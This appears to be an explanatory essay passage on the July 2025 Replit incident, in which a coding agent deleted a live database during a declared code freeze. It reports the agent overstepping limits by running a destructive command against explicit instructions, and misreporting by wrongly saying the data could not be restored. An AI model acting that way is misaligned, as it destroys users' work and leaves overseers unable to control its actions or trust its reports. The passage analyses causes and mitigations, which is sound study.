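Much less evidence survives from the Replit incident of July 2025. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had imposed a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction in eleven all-caps warnings.

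Lemkin posted screenshots of the agent's explanation, which suggests several kinds of failure. According to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent wrote that it saw an apparently empty database, panicked, and ran a command it thought was safe because another tool had reported no changes. If so, it acted on a false belief about the command.

But the agent also wrote that it had violated an explicit instruction to make no more changes without permission. The instruction applied to safe commands too, so believing the command was harmless didn't justify running it. If the agent took the instruction into account and meant to follow it, this was a knowing-doing gap. If it prioritized repairing the app over obeying, the fault was in its goal. It may also have lost track of the instruction during a long session.

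We can't tell from the explanation which of these happened. The agent gave it only afterwards, under hostile questioning. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes another of its answers, that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A model can produce a sentence like that because people often explain accidents this way. The explanation is also incomplete, because if the database already looked empty before the command ran, either the agent's queries were faulty or something had already removed the data.

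The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) reports that restoring an earlier version worked. Lemkin accused the agent of lying. But TechTarget reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents, so the agent is at least as likely to have believed what it said. If Lemkin had accepted its answer, he could have lost the data permanently.

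None of these accounts includes a risk estimate that the agent gave before running the command, so there is no reported belief to compare with the action. NDTV quotes Masad as promising a postmortem to establish exactly what happened.

Replit could reduce the danger without settling the question. SaaStr explains that the app had used the same database for development and live data. Fortune (2025) reports that Masad told users Replit would separate the two automatically and improve its system for restoring data. An agent confined to the development database could still misjudge a command or ignore an instruction, but it couldn't delete the live records.
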